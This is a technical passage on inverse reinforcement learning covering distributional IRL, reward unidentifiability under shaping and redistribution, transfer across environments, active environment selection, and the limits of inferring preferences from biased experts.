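All the methods above compare expected returns, or quantities that depend on them, so they cannot capture how much a reward varies. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) fits a probability distribution of rewards to each state and action, motivated partly by neuroscience, where dopamine signals linked to reward vary considerably between trials. This distribution differs from the Bayesian posterior, which describes an observer's uncertainty about a fixed reward.

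The comparison uses stochastic dominance. The expert's returns dominate the learner's if, for every threshold, the expert is at least as likely to exceed it. With $F_E$ and $F_\pi$ as the probabilities that the expert's and the learner's returns fall at or below $z$, the violation is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \max\left(F_E(z) - F_\pi(z),\, 0\right) dz.$$

Suppose the expert always earns 1, and the learner earns 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both average 1, so a method that matches averages would not correct the learner. The violation is 0.5, because the learner exceeds every threshold between 1 and 2 half the time and the expert never does. Wu and colleagues adjust the rewards to reduce the violation and train a policy that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Their method suits an expert who seems to care about risk. It works from fixed recordings, and it recovered reward distributions in synthetic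 tests and from recordings of animals.

### Choosing a method

The first thing to settle is usually whether the dynamics are known, since this rules out the most options.

| Method | What it needs besides demonstrations | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | Dynamics, and ideally the expert's full policy | One reward |
| Feature matching | Features, and a planner or simulator | Policies, with weights as a by-product |
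| Bayesian IRL | A prior and, in the basic version, the dynamics | A distribution over rewards |
| Maximum entropy | Dynamics | One reward and a policy |
| GAIL | A simulator or the real environment | A policy |
| AIRL | A simulator or the real environment | A policy and a reward |
| Soft-Q methods | Nothing further in the offline version | A policy, with a reward by calculation |

Maximum causal entropy is a sensible default when the dynamics are known and the state space is small enough to sweep through repeatedly. It tolerates mistakes in the demonstrations, handles random transitions correctly and has a simple gradient. The Google Maps work shows that a large state space can also be manageable, but its road network was convenient because most junctions had fewer than ten exits and the planner could treat outcomes as certain. Continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, generally requires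 one of the sample-based methods.

When a half-trained policy can't be run, as in medicine or the study of wild animals, the learner must work from recordings alone. Research has moved toward methods that can do this. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) reviews five IRL methods in detail. The four published since 2022 train on fixed data, while the one from 2016 needs interaction.

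The amount of data limits how flexible the reward can be. One parameter per road is reasonable with 110 million trips, but it would be far too many for the roughly 13,000 trips that Ziebart and colleagues had. Their 22 features suited that amount of data better. With only a handful of demonstrations, the inferred reward will depend heavily on assumptions with any method. Bayesian IRL has the advantage there because its prior makes the assumptions explicit and its posterior stays wide when data are scarce.

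Someone who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment can ignore the reward and use GAIL, a soft-Q method or plain behaviour cloning. Understanding the expert, or planning in a changed environment, requires a method that returns a reward. Barnes and colleagues had a practical reason to learn a reward, even though their product only gives directions. A routing policy needs separate entries for every destination, so its size grows with the square of the number of road segments, whereas one reward serves all destinations. They could calculate the reward for each segment once, store the results and use an ordinary route planner to find routes.

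## What demonstrations leave undecided, and how further environments help

Many other rewards usually explain the demonstrations as well as the one a fitting algorithm returns, and more demonstrations from the same environment do not rule them out. Some of these alternatives are the expert's reward on a different scale. Others are consistent with everything the expert did but make a different action optimal once the environment changes. Anyone who wants to reuse a recovered reward therefore needs to know which alternatives the data have ruled out, and whether demonstrations from another environment would rule out more.

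### Rewards that differ only in their units

Demonstrations by a perfect expert can never rule out the reward that is zero everywhere. Under the noisy behavioural models, demonstrations in which a player almost always walks right can rule it out, because an expert with nothing to gain would choose actions at random.

Multiplying every score by the same positive number also leaves a perfect expert's behaviour unchanged. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change it either, if the process never stops. In the corridor, where the round ends at the coin, an extra point per step would make wandering forever the best policy, just as GAIL's constant score did. The original reward and the one with the extra point are equivalent only if the player keeps collecting that point after reaching the coin.

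Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. For rewards that score only the state, they prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when one can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. For example, the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, which result from subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity, together with the zero reward, representational unidentifiability, and regard it as unavoidable and mostly superficial.

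Amin and Singh describe a more serious ambiguity, which they call experimental unidentifiability. It occurs when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the observer watched the expert, but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value a square y somewhat less and pass through y whenever y lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then it values y, and the distances indicate how much. The goals "reach the coin" and "go right" are ambiguous in the same way.

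### Potential shaping

Some equivalent rewards look nothing like each other. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping adds to every step the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ the added terms cancel in pairs:

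$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

After $n$ steps the only other term left is $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$, which approaches zero as the path continues. (If rounds end, the final state needs a potential of zero.) Every path from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Skalse and Abate show that all the Q-values of a state $s$, including the soft Q-values of maximum causal entropy, fall by $\Phi(s)$. The gaps between actions therefore stay the same, and a noisy expert would make the same mistakes at the same rates.

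One possible potential for each cell in the corridor is the best return available from it: 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the first four cells, and 0 for the cell where the round ends. With this potential, every step to the right scores exactly 0, including the step onto the coin. Steps to the left score −0.15, −0.17 and −0.19 from the second, third and fourth cells, and bumping into the left-hand wall scores −0.07. These scores are the coin reward after shaping, and they rank every policy in the corridor in the same order as the original coin reward. But someone who read them would probably conclude that the expert dislikes going left and doesn't care about the coin.

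This makes it risky to infer an expert's motives from a recovered reward. If an algorithm returns a reward with no bonus for the coin, that alone is not evidence that the expert did not care about coins.

### Moving reward between possible next states

When an action has uncertain outcomes, an expert who maximises expected return responds only to their average payoff. Two rewards with the same average for every state and action therefore produce the same behaviour:

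$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R'(s,a,s')\right].$$

Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution, or next-state redistribution. It can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another, by amounts that cancel when weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, and it can assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

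Suppose an expert chooses once between two actions. Action a leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal chance, and action b always gives a reward of 0.5. Under reward $R$, outcome 1 is worth 0 and outcome 2 is worth 2. Reward $R'$ swaps these values. Action a is worth 1 on average under either reward, 0.5 more than b, so an expert maximizing average reward would choose a in both cases.

Suppose that a always leads to outcome 1. Choosing a then gives a reward of 0 under $R$, so b is better, but a reward of 2 under $R'$, so a is still better. If the expert's reward was $R$ and the algorithm recovered $R'$, a planner using the recovered reward would choose a and get 0.5 less true reward than b gives. No amount of data from the original environment could have prevented this.

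### What each behavioural model settles

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the three standard behavioural models. They assume that the observer knows the expert's entire policy, the dynamics and the discount factor, and that the expert can reach every state. Their results therefore describe the ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data.

For Boltzmann-rational behaviour and for maximum causal entropy, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution, and nothing else. The Boltzmann formula shows why. Taking logarithms gives

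$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\left[Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{*}(s,a')\right],$$

so an observer who knows $\beta$ can calculate the gap between any two actions in a state. The overall level of the Q-values in that state remains unknown, and shaping can change it freely. Once the observer has picked a level for every state, the Q-values imply an average reward for each action, but not how that average divides among the next states.

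With five states and two actions, a reward that may depend on the state, the action and the next state consists of 50 numbers. The expert's behaviour supplies five constraints, one gap per state, which leaves 45 dimensions undetermined. Shaping accounts for five of these and redistribution for the other 40, although many of those 40 concern moves that the dynamics make impossible.

This ambiguity does not matter as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive rescaling. If the behavioural model is correct, a reward recovered from either kind of noisy expert therefore ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the observer watched the expert.

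A perfectly optimal expert reveals less, because its choices show which action is best but not by how much. We can build another reward that fits by choosing a new value for every state, then setting the rewards so that optimal actions exactly achieve these values and all other actions fall short. The optimal policies stay the same, but the ranking of the other policies can change. If a commuter always takes route A, an observer learns nothing about whether B is better than C, which will matter if A closes. If two actions are equally good and the expert always picks the same one, the other may look worse than it is, so the observer may not even be able to identify all the optimal policies.

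### Why transfer comes without a guarantee

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three models can guarantee that a recovered reward has the right optimal policies once the dynamics change, even in only one state. The same holds when the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. However small the change is, the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour can then be the maximum distance apart, on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1.

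The choice between a and b helps to explain how a small change can cause a large error. Let outcome 1 have reward $1 - k$ and outcome 2 have reward $1 + k$. Every value of $k$ fits the original behaviour, and $R$ and $R'$ are the cases $k = 1$ and $k = -1$. Suppose the chance of outcome 1 rises from 50% to 51%. Action a is now worth $1 - 0.02k$, which is 0.98 under $R$ and 1.02 under $R'$, so a is still the better choice under both. But with $k = 30$, which fits the demonstrations equally well, the outcomes give rewards of −29 and 31, action a is worth only 0.4, and b becomes the better choice.

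The theorem therefore concerns the worst reward in a very large set. If an observer knew that both payoffs lay between 0 and 2, then $k$ would lie between −1 and 1, and the chance of outcome 1 would have to pass 75% before the candidates could disagree. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, gives a general result of this kind. For noisy experts and rewards of limited size, a reward recovered in one environment works almost as well in another if the dynamics are close enough.

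Shaping causes the corresponding problem with the discount factor, because it moves reward between earlier and later steps at a rate set by $\gamma$. Skalse and Abate use an environment in which an agent can go straight to a destination or stop at an intermediate state first. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1, and the detour gives 0.5 on its first step and 0 on its second. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an equivalent reward function gives 90.5 on the detour's first step and −100 on its second, since $90.5 - 0.9 \times 100 = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0.89$, the detour is worth 1.5 under this new reward, more than the direct route, but still only 0.5 under the original.

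The theorems show that behaviour alone can't guarantee that a recovered reward will transfer. This doesn't mean that recovered rewards usually transfer badly, because fitting algorithms also have priors and penalties that steer them away from payoffs such as 90.5 and −100. When a reward does transfer, it is partly because of these extra assumptions, which may not suit the next task.

### Experimenting on the expert

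An observer can also change the environment and see how the agent responds. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who has complete control over the dynamics and can make any action lead to any state with any probability. The experimenter pairs up the states and builds an environment where the agent can either stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Because one environment tests every pair, each round eliminates half the candidates for best state, and a few rounds identify it. The same procedure finds the worst state.

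The experimenter then scores the remaining states between these two extremes. In each one, the agent chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter raises $\alpha$ if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if the agent stays. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent switches gives the state's score. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about 21 environments, seven for each stage. The number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision.

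Nobody has that much control over a real environment, so Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed set of environments. After each experiment, some region of possible rewards remains consistent with the observations so far. Their algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in this region's volume, whatever the agent does. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

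Amin and Singh tested the idea on grids of 10 by 10 squares in which the experimenter could place walls. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave a reward of 1, and the rest gave none. When observers saw the agent's complete policy in only one maze, their largest error in a square's reward averaged more than 5, even with the best maze and penalty setting that Amin and Singh found. More demonstrations in the same maze would not have helped, since these observers already knew what the agent would do from every square.

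Amin, Jiang and Singh continued this work in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the aim is to do well on new tasks instead of reproducing behaviour on old ones. They also discuss cooperative IRL, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and the person can actively help the machine learn the reward. They argue that cooperation does not solve the identification problem as long as there is only one environment.

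### When two environments are enough

Amin and Singh's experts are perfect optimisers, so each choice shows only which option is better. A noisy expert's choice probabilities carry more information, and two environments can then be enough. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that combining several environments reduces ambiguity about the reward for maximum causal entropy experts whose reward depends on the state and the action. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues gave a rank condition that tests whether two environments are enough.

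A reward that depends only on the state and action leaves no room for redistribution, but shaping remains. In this form, the changes that an environment cannot detect are those that can be written as $\Phi(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\Phi(s')$, and they depend on the dynamics $P$. Let $E$ be the matrix that copies each state's potential to all of its actions, so that the columns of $E - \gamma P$ span the undetectable changes. With $|S|$ states and two sets of dynamics $P_1$ and $P_2$, the condition is

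$$\text{rank}\left[\,E - \gamma P_1 \quad E - \gamma P_2\,\right] = 2|S| - 1.$$

In each environment, $|S|$ independent changes to the reward are undetectable. Adding a constant to every reward is undetectable in both, so the rank is at most $2|S| - 1$. If the rank reaches that maximum, no other kind of change is undetectable in both environments, and together they determine the reward up to a constant. In a process that never ends, such a reward leads to the right behaviour under any dynamics and any discount factor.

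In the corridor, swapping the left and right buttons gives a suitable second environment. Suppose the player remains in the coin's cell after reaching it, and the expert earns a point for every step spent there. A reward then consists of ten numbers, one for each combination of cell and button. Demonstrations with the normal buttons fit a reward that only penalises the left button in the first four cells. After the swap, the expert reaches the coin by pressing left, which rules out that reward. The rank is 9, the value the condition requires for five states.

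The two environments still do not distinguish the coin from the right-hand cell. The rank condition concerns the states in the model, and in all of them the coin is at the right-hand end. An observer could confirm that the condition holds, recover the reward of every cell, and still not know whether the expert would follow the coin if somebody moved it.

### When two environments are almost the same

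The rank condition also assumes that the observer knows both experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it can be misleading when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. Their example has two states, one of which gives a point per step. The expert's actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and a very slight effect in the second. The rank condition holds however slight that effect is. But because the experts can hardly influence which state they reach, the observer learns almost nothing from their behaviour about which state they prefer, and the opposite of the true reward explains both experts' behaviour nearly perfectly. A planner using that opposite reward performs very poorly in a third environment, where actions do control the state.

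Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are. The data from each environment confine the reward to a band around the true reward, and the band extends without limit in that environment's undetectable directions. Two bands that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small region, but if they are nearly parallel, the overlap is long and thin and contains rewards far from the true one. Principal angles extend the idea of an angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The smallest principal angle between two environments is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in both, so the useful one is the second smallest, $\theta_2$.

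Suppose both experts lose at most $\hat{\varepsilon}$ under the recovered reward compared with its optimal policies. Then the loss of true reward under any new dynamics is at most

$$\frac{C\,\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sin^{2}(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the problem and the expert's noise. Reducing $\theta_2$ from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about ninety times larger. The constant can be enormous (for the usual entropy bonus it grows exponentially with the planning horizon), so the formula is not much help in deciding how many demonstrations to collect. It is more useful for comparing pairs of environments.

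A simulation supported that use. Two experts crossed a grid, one with a north wind and the other with an equally strong east wind. Stronger winds made the two experts' dynamics differ more and increased $\theta_2$. The recovered rewards then transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with shifted action labels.

### Letting the learner choose where to watch

If some environments reveal more than others, a learner should be able to need fewer demonstrations by choosing among them. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) proposed a method for this, which they call environment design. As Villin and colleagues describe it, the learner looks for dynamics in which its current reward estimate is likely to perform worst and requests the next demonstration there. This produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at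 random, but the method had no theoretical guarantee.

Villin and colleagues give a guarantee in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the November 2026 paper whose comparison of learners appeared in the first section. The learner has a fixed list of environments that differ only in their dynamics. In each of $n$ rounds, it picks one and receives $m$ expert trajectories. The goal is to infer a reward that performs well even in the listed environment where that reward performs worst. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is a maximum causal entropy agent with a known amount of noise.

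The learner measures how much an environment can reveal about the weights by how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a change in them. This sensitivity forms a matrix $H_P$, the curvature of the expert's optimal value. If $H_P$ is zero in some direction, changing the weights in that direction would not affect the expert's behaviour, so the learner cannot detect the change from any number of demonstrations in that environment. Potential shaping and rewards in unreachable states both create such directions.

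Adding up the matrices from all rounds so far gives the accumulated information $H_k$. With high probability, the true weights $\theta^{E}$ then lie close to the estimate $\theta_k$ in the following sense:

$$(\theta_k - \theta^{E})^{\top} H_k\, (\theta_k - \theta^{E}) \le \rho_k^2.$$

This region is an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions where the learner has more data. The radius $\rho_k$ shrinks as each round adds more trajectories.

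The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so an early estimate could send it to the wrong environments. It therefore begins with a warm-up, in which it takes the environments in rotation until it has enough information about even the least-explored direction. After that, its estimates of the curvature are reliable enough to guide its choices, and it always picks the environment with the largest information gain:

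$$g_k(P) = \left\lVert H_k^{-1/2}\, H_P\, H_k^{-1/2} \right\rVert.$$

Suppose the learner has accumulated 100 units of information in one direction and 1 in another. Environment A would add 10 units in the first direction, and environment B would add 1 in the second. The gain is the new information divided by the information already accumulated in that direction, which is $10/100 = 0.1$ for A and $1/1 = 1$ for B. The learner therefore picks B, although A would add more information in absolute terms. After one round in B, the second direction has 2 units, so B's gain falls to $1/2 = 0.5$.

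Up to a constant, the current reward's loss in an environment is at most that environment's information gain multiplied by $\rho_k^2$, so the environment with the largest gain is also the one where the reward may do worst. If the learner chooses the environment with the largest gain in each round, the worst loss across the list falls at a rate of order $1/n$ in the number of rounds $n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, whereas the bound for simple rotation gets worse with every redundant environment. For dynamics outside the list, there may be a further error that never shrinks, because no environment on the list reveals anything about the relevant part of the reward.

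In one experiment, the list consisted of 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. A learner that chose its mazes and skipped the warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case loss that rotation reached with 100. The guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up, which took about 60 trajectories to catch up with the learner that skipped it. Nobody can calculate the required warm-up exactly, because it depends on the unknown weights. The experiments used a third of the budget for the warm-up, which Villin and colleagues acknowledge was probably too cautious.

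The learner often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls blocked every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. A person picking environments for a demonstration would probably have left these mazes out.

Choosing environments helps mainly when some are more informative than others. In the first section's comparison on small random decision processes, the learner that chose its environments without a warm-up did best after training on the uneven pool. Its worst loss across 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics, multiplied by 100, was 12.6, compared with 13.6 with a warm-up, 16.5 for environment design and 19.6 for rotation. After training on the evenly varied pool, all four scored between 2.9 and 3.3 on the same scale. When every environment revealed the same information, choosing made no difference,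 and plain imitation was competitive with learning a reward.

The method should suit a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. If alternating between choosing environments and collecting demonstrations is impractical, the learner can select all the environments in advance. But so far Villin and colleagues have tested the method only on small simulated problems, and it must solve a separate planning problem for every environment it has used.

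### How the guarantees fit with the impossibility theorems

Skalse and Abate's theorems concern an observer who watches an expert in one environment and considers every possible reward. These guarantees change at least one of those conditions, so they do not contradict the theorems.

Restricting the rewards can greatly reduce the ambiguity. If the reward cannot depend on the next state, redistribution is no longer possible. Shaping still is, as the rank condition shows, so one environment is generally not enough without a further restriction. Skalse and Abate point out that shaping is also ruled out if the reward function rewards only a single transition.

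But a restriction is useful only if the expert's reward satisfies it. In the choice between a and b, an observer might assume that a has the same payoff whatever its outcome. The demonstrations then determine that this payoff is 1, which removes the ambiguity. When a starts leading to outcome 1 every time, the observer will confidently recommend it. If the expert's reward is really $R$, following that advice loses 0.5 in reward, as before.

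Watching the expert after the change would avoid the mistake, since an expert with reward $R$ would switch to b and one with reward $R'$ would not. The number of environments needed depends on what the reward can express. If a had three possible outcomes, two sets of probabilities would give only two equations for three unknown payoffs. The result that two environments can be enough relies on the assumption that payoffs do not depend on the outcome.

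The guarantees for noisy experts also depend heavily on the behavioural model. They rely on the expert's error rates to indicate how much better one action is than another, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain without that information. Villin and colleagues show that their results still hold when the model is moderately wrong, for example about the noise level, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed optimum. Adding environments does not remove this error, because an observer who is wrong about how the expert chooses will misread the demonstrations in all of them.

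## When the expert makes systematic mistakes

How badly an observer misreads an expert depends on the kind of mistakes the expert makes. In the noisy behavioural models, mistakes are random, and those that lose more reward are rarer. But people often make the same mistake every time, and an algorithm that uses one of these models will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference.

### A plan made and then abandoned

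Suppose the corridor has a side passage with a token in it. The expert values the coin at 5 and the token at 3, and the round ends when the player picks up either. The token is four steps from the start and the coin is six.

An expert who slips at random might take the token in two rounds out of ten, but this hardly affects what an observer infers. Suppose the observer compares "the coin is worth 2 more" with "the token is worth 2 more", using the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen item by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so eight coins and two tokens favour the coin by about 160,000 to 1.

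Now suppose the expert discounts hyperbolically, so that a reward $d$ steps away is worth $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. At the start, the coin is worth $5/7 \approx 0.71$ and the token $3/5 = 0.60$, so the expert sets out for the coin. When the expert is one step from the token, the coin is still three steps away. The token is now worth $3/2 = 1.5$ and the coin $5/4 = 1.25$, so the expert takes the token in every round. After ten rounds, the same observer wrongly concludes, at odds of nearly 500 million to 1, that the expert prefers tokens, and further rounds make the observer more certain. Exponential discounting cannot cause such a reversal, because walking three steps closer multiplies both values by the same factor.

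*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" includes hyperbolic discounting, a bias towards immediate rewards, in its model of the expert's behaviour. In its example, simulated people walk to lunch in a small grid of streets, where the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe passes a doughnut shop. A "naive" discounter doesn't foresee the temptation, takes the short route and ends up in the shop. A "sophisticated" one foresees it and takes a longer route. The algorithm calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise and discounting are, given the observed walks.

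In one test, the walker chose doughnuts on two days out of three and took the long way round to the cafe on the third. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, because the detour made sense as an attempt to avoid temptation. A model that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. This nearly even split is weak support for the algorithm. In another experiment, people who had no history of the walker's choices often suggested simpler explanations, such as the walker not knowing that a closer doughnut shop was open.

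### Any reward fits, given the right planner

Evans and colleagues chose which biases to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm can't learn both the biases and the preferences from behaviour without further assumptions.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the person's reward function, and the planner $p$ is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer who knows the whole policy $\pi$ can rule out only the pairs for which $p(R) \neq \pi$. That leaves every reward function possible, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$.

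Three of the pairs that fit are clearly useless as explanations. Here is how each would describe the original corridor expert, who always walks right to the coin:

| Planner | Reward | Description of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Produces $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Walks right by reflex and wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate score | 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, otherwise 0 | Enjoys each step right for its own sake |
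| Takes the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 for doing what $\pi$ does, otherwise 0 | Dislikes each step right and always does what it dislikes |

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to distinguish the three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each pair in the table consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, so all three are close to the minimum length.

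The true pair is probably more complex, because it has to separate what the person wants from the person's errors. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only the resulting offers, but the true pair must also specify how much of each offer was bias. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by the fact that many attempts to find a simple rule for separating preferences from errors have failed.

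Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish the true reward from its opposite. Any planner and reward $(p, R)$ produce the same policy as $(-p, -R)$, where $-R$ is the reward with its sign reversed and $-p$ is a planner that reverses the sign again before planning. The second pair is at most slightly longer. It describes someone who hates coins and plans expertly to get the outcome they like least. A machine that used this description to help the expert would keep the expert away from coins.

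In the previous section, watching the expert in more environments helped because the observer already knew how the expert turned rewards into actions. For example, swapping the left and right buttons showed that the expert didn't simply dislike the left button. But after the swap, an expert who hated coins and chose the outcome it liked least would press left, just like an expert who wanted coins and tried to get them. Both would act the same way in every environment, so the observer couldn't tell which description was correct even after watching the expert in all of them.

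To choose between possible explanations of the expert's behavior, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is a claim about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot establish. One example is that people usually act in ways that help them get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are does not imply how they ought to be.

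### How strong is the impossibility argument?

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the one-character program "0" and all other pairs need extremely long programs. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. This restriction seems fair, because anyone designing a language to favour the true pair would already need to know it.

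Two pairs that are "about as simple" can still differ greatly in probability. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit of program length, so ten extra bits would make a pair about a thousand times less likely. But the false pair is not guaranteed to be the longer one, since a rule that picks the lowest score is about as short as one that picks the highest.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that, for the three pairs in the table, counting running time as well as length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude those three, but other artificial pairs could divide the complexity evenly.

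The argument also assumes that behaviour is the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give an example where looking inside the agent would help. Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want Bob's money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his are better. If Alice were a computer program, an observer might learn from her code whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to work out what the variables in the code stand for, and the equivalent task is even harder with a human brain. Asking Alice would also provide evidence, but her answer is more behaviour, and using it requires an assumption about her honesty and self-knowledge.

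The most obvious objection is that people infer one another's goals all the time. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can do this even when they see only a failed attempt. Their algorithm does something similar by assuming that an agent plans a little way ahead, acts and then plans again, so a wrong turn can still be evidence of the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann reply to the objection that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions. Workable assumptions therefore exist, which makes the theorem less discouraging than it first appears. But they also cite evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and that one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions.

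Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had raised the underlying problem in a 2015 essay. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He called the task of finding a reasonable account of what that person wants the "easy goal inference problem", and considered it wide open. He agreed that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. A perfect predictive model would let a machine imitate a person, but doing better than the person requires identifying which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy doesn't show that.

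### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a behavioural model and hope it is close enough to the expert's actual behaviour. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the three standard models still allow the objective to be inferred correctly, again assuming unlimited data.

In the Boltzmann model, assuming the wrong value of $\beta$ does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies. For example, an observer who assumes half the true $\beta$ infers a reward twice as large, which gives the same ranking. The same is true of a wrong entropy weight $\alpha$ in the maximum causal entropy model. These are the only errors under which the two models still recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly.

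Under the weaker requirement that the recovered reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, the Boltzmann model tolerates any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This covers many kinds of noise, but not the hyperbolic discounter, whose most frequent choice at the side passage is the worse one. The perfect-optimality model tolerates no error under either requirement. The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ranks the maximum causal entropy model between the other two in robustness.

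None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In the earlier example, a player has a token worth 0.5 one step to the left and a coin worth 1 four steps to the right. An expert with $\gamma = 0.7$ values the coin at 0.343 and prefers the token by 0.157. An observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ values the coin at 0.729, and has to raise the token's reward to 0.886 to explain a preference of the same size. A machine using these rewards with $\gamma = 0.9$ would take the token, although the coin is better at that discount factor under the true rewards.

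The error in this example is moderate because the discount factors are far apart and only two rewards are possible. Skalse and Abate prove that when any reward function is possible, even a tiny error in the discount factor or the dynamics can put the recovered reward half the maximum distance from the true one. The cause is the same as in their results on transfer.

Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the expert's action probabilities can reverse the inferred reward, but the proof relies on experts who barely care what happens and so act almost at random. They note that such experts are unlikely and that it would be natural to exclude them.

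Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too have a negative theorem, in which a tiny error in the model leads to a very large error in the reward, but it requires an expert whose bias affects exactly the actions that happened to be recorded. Their main result is a bound on the average error. Let $\theta^{*}$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, $\pi^{*}$ the expert's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model of it. Then

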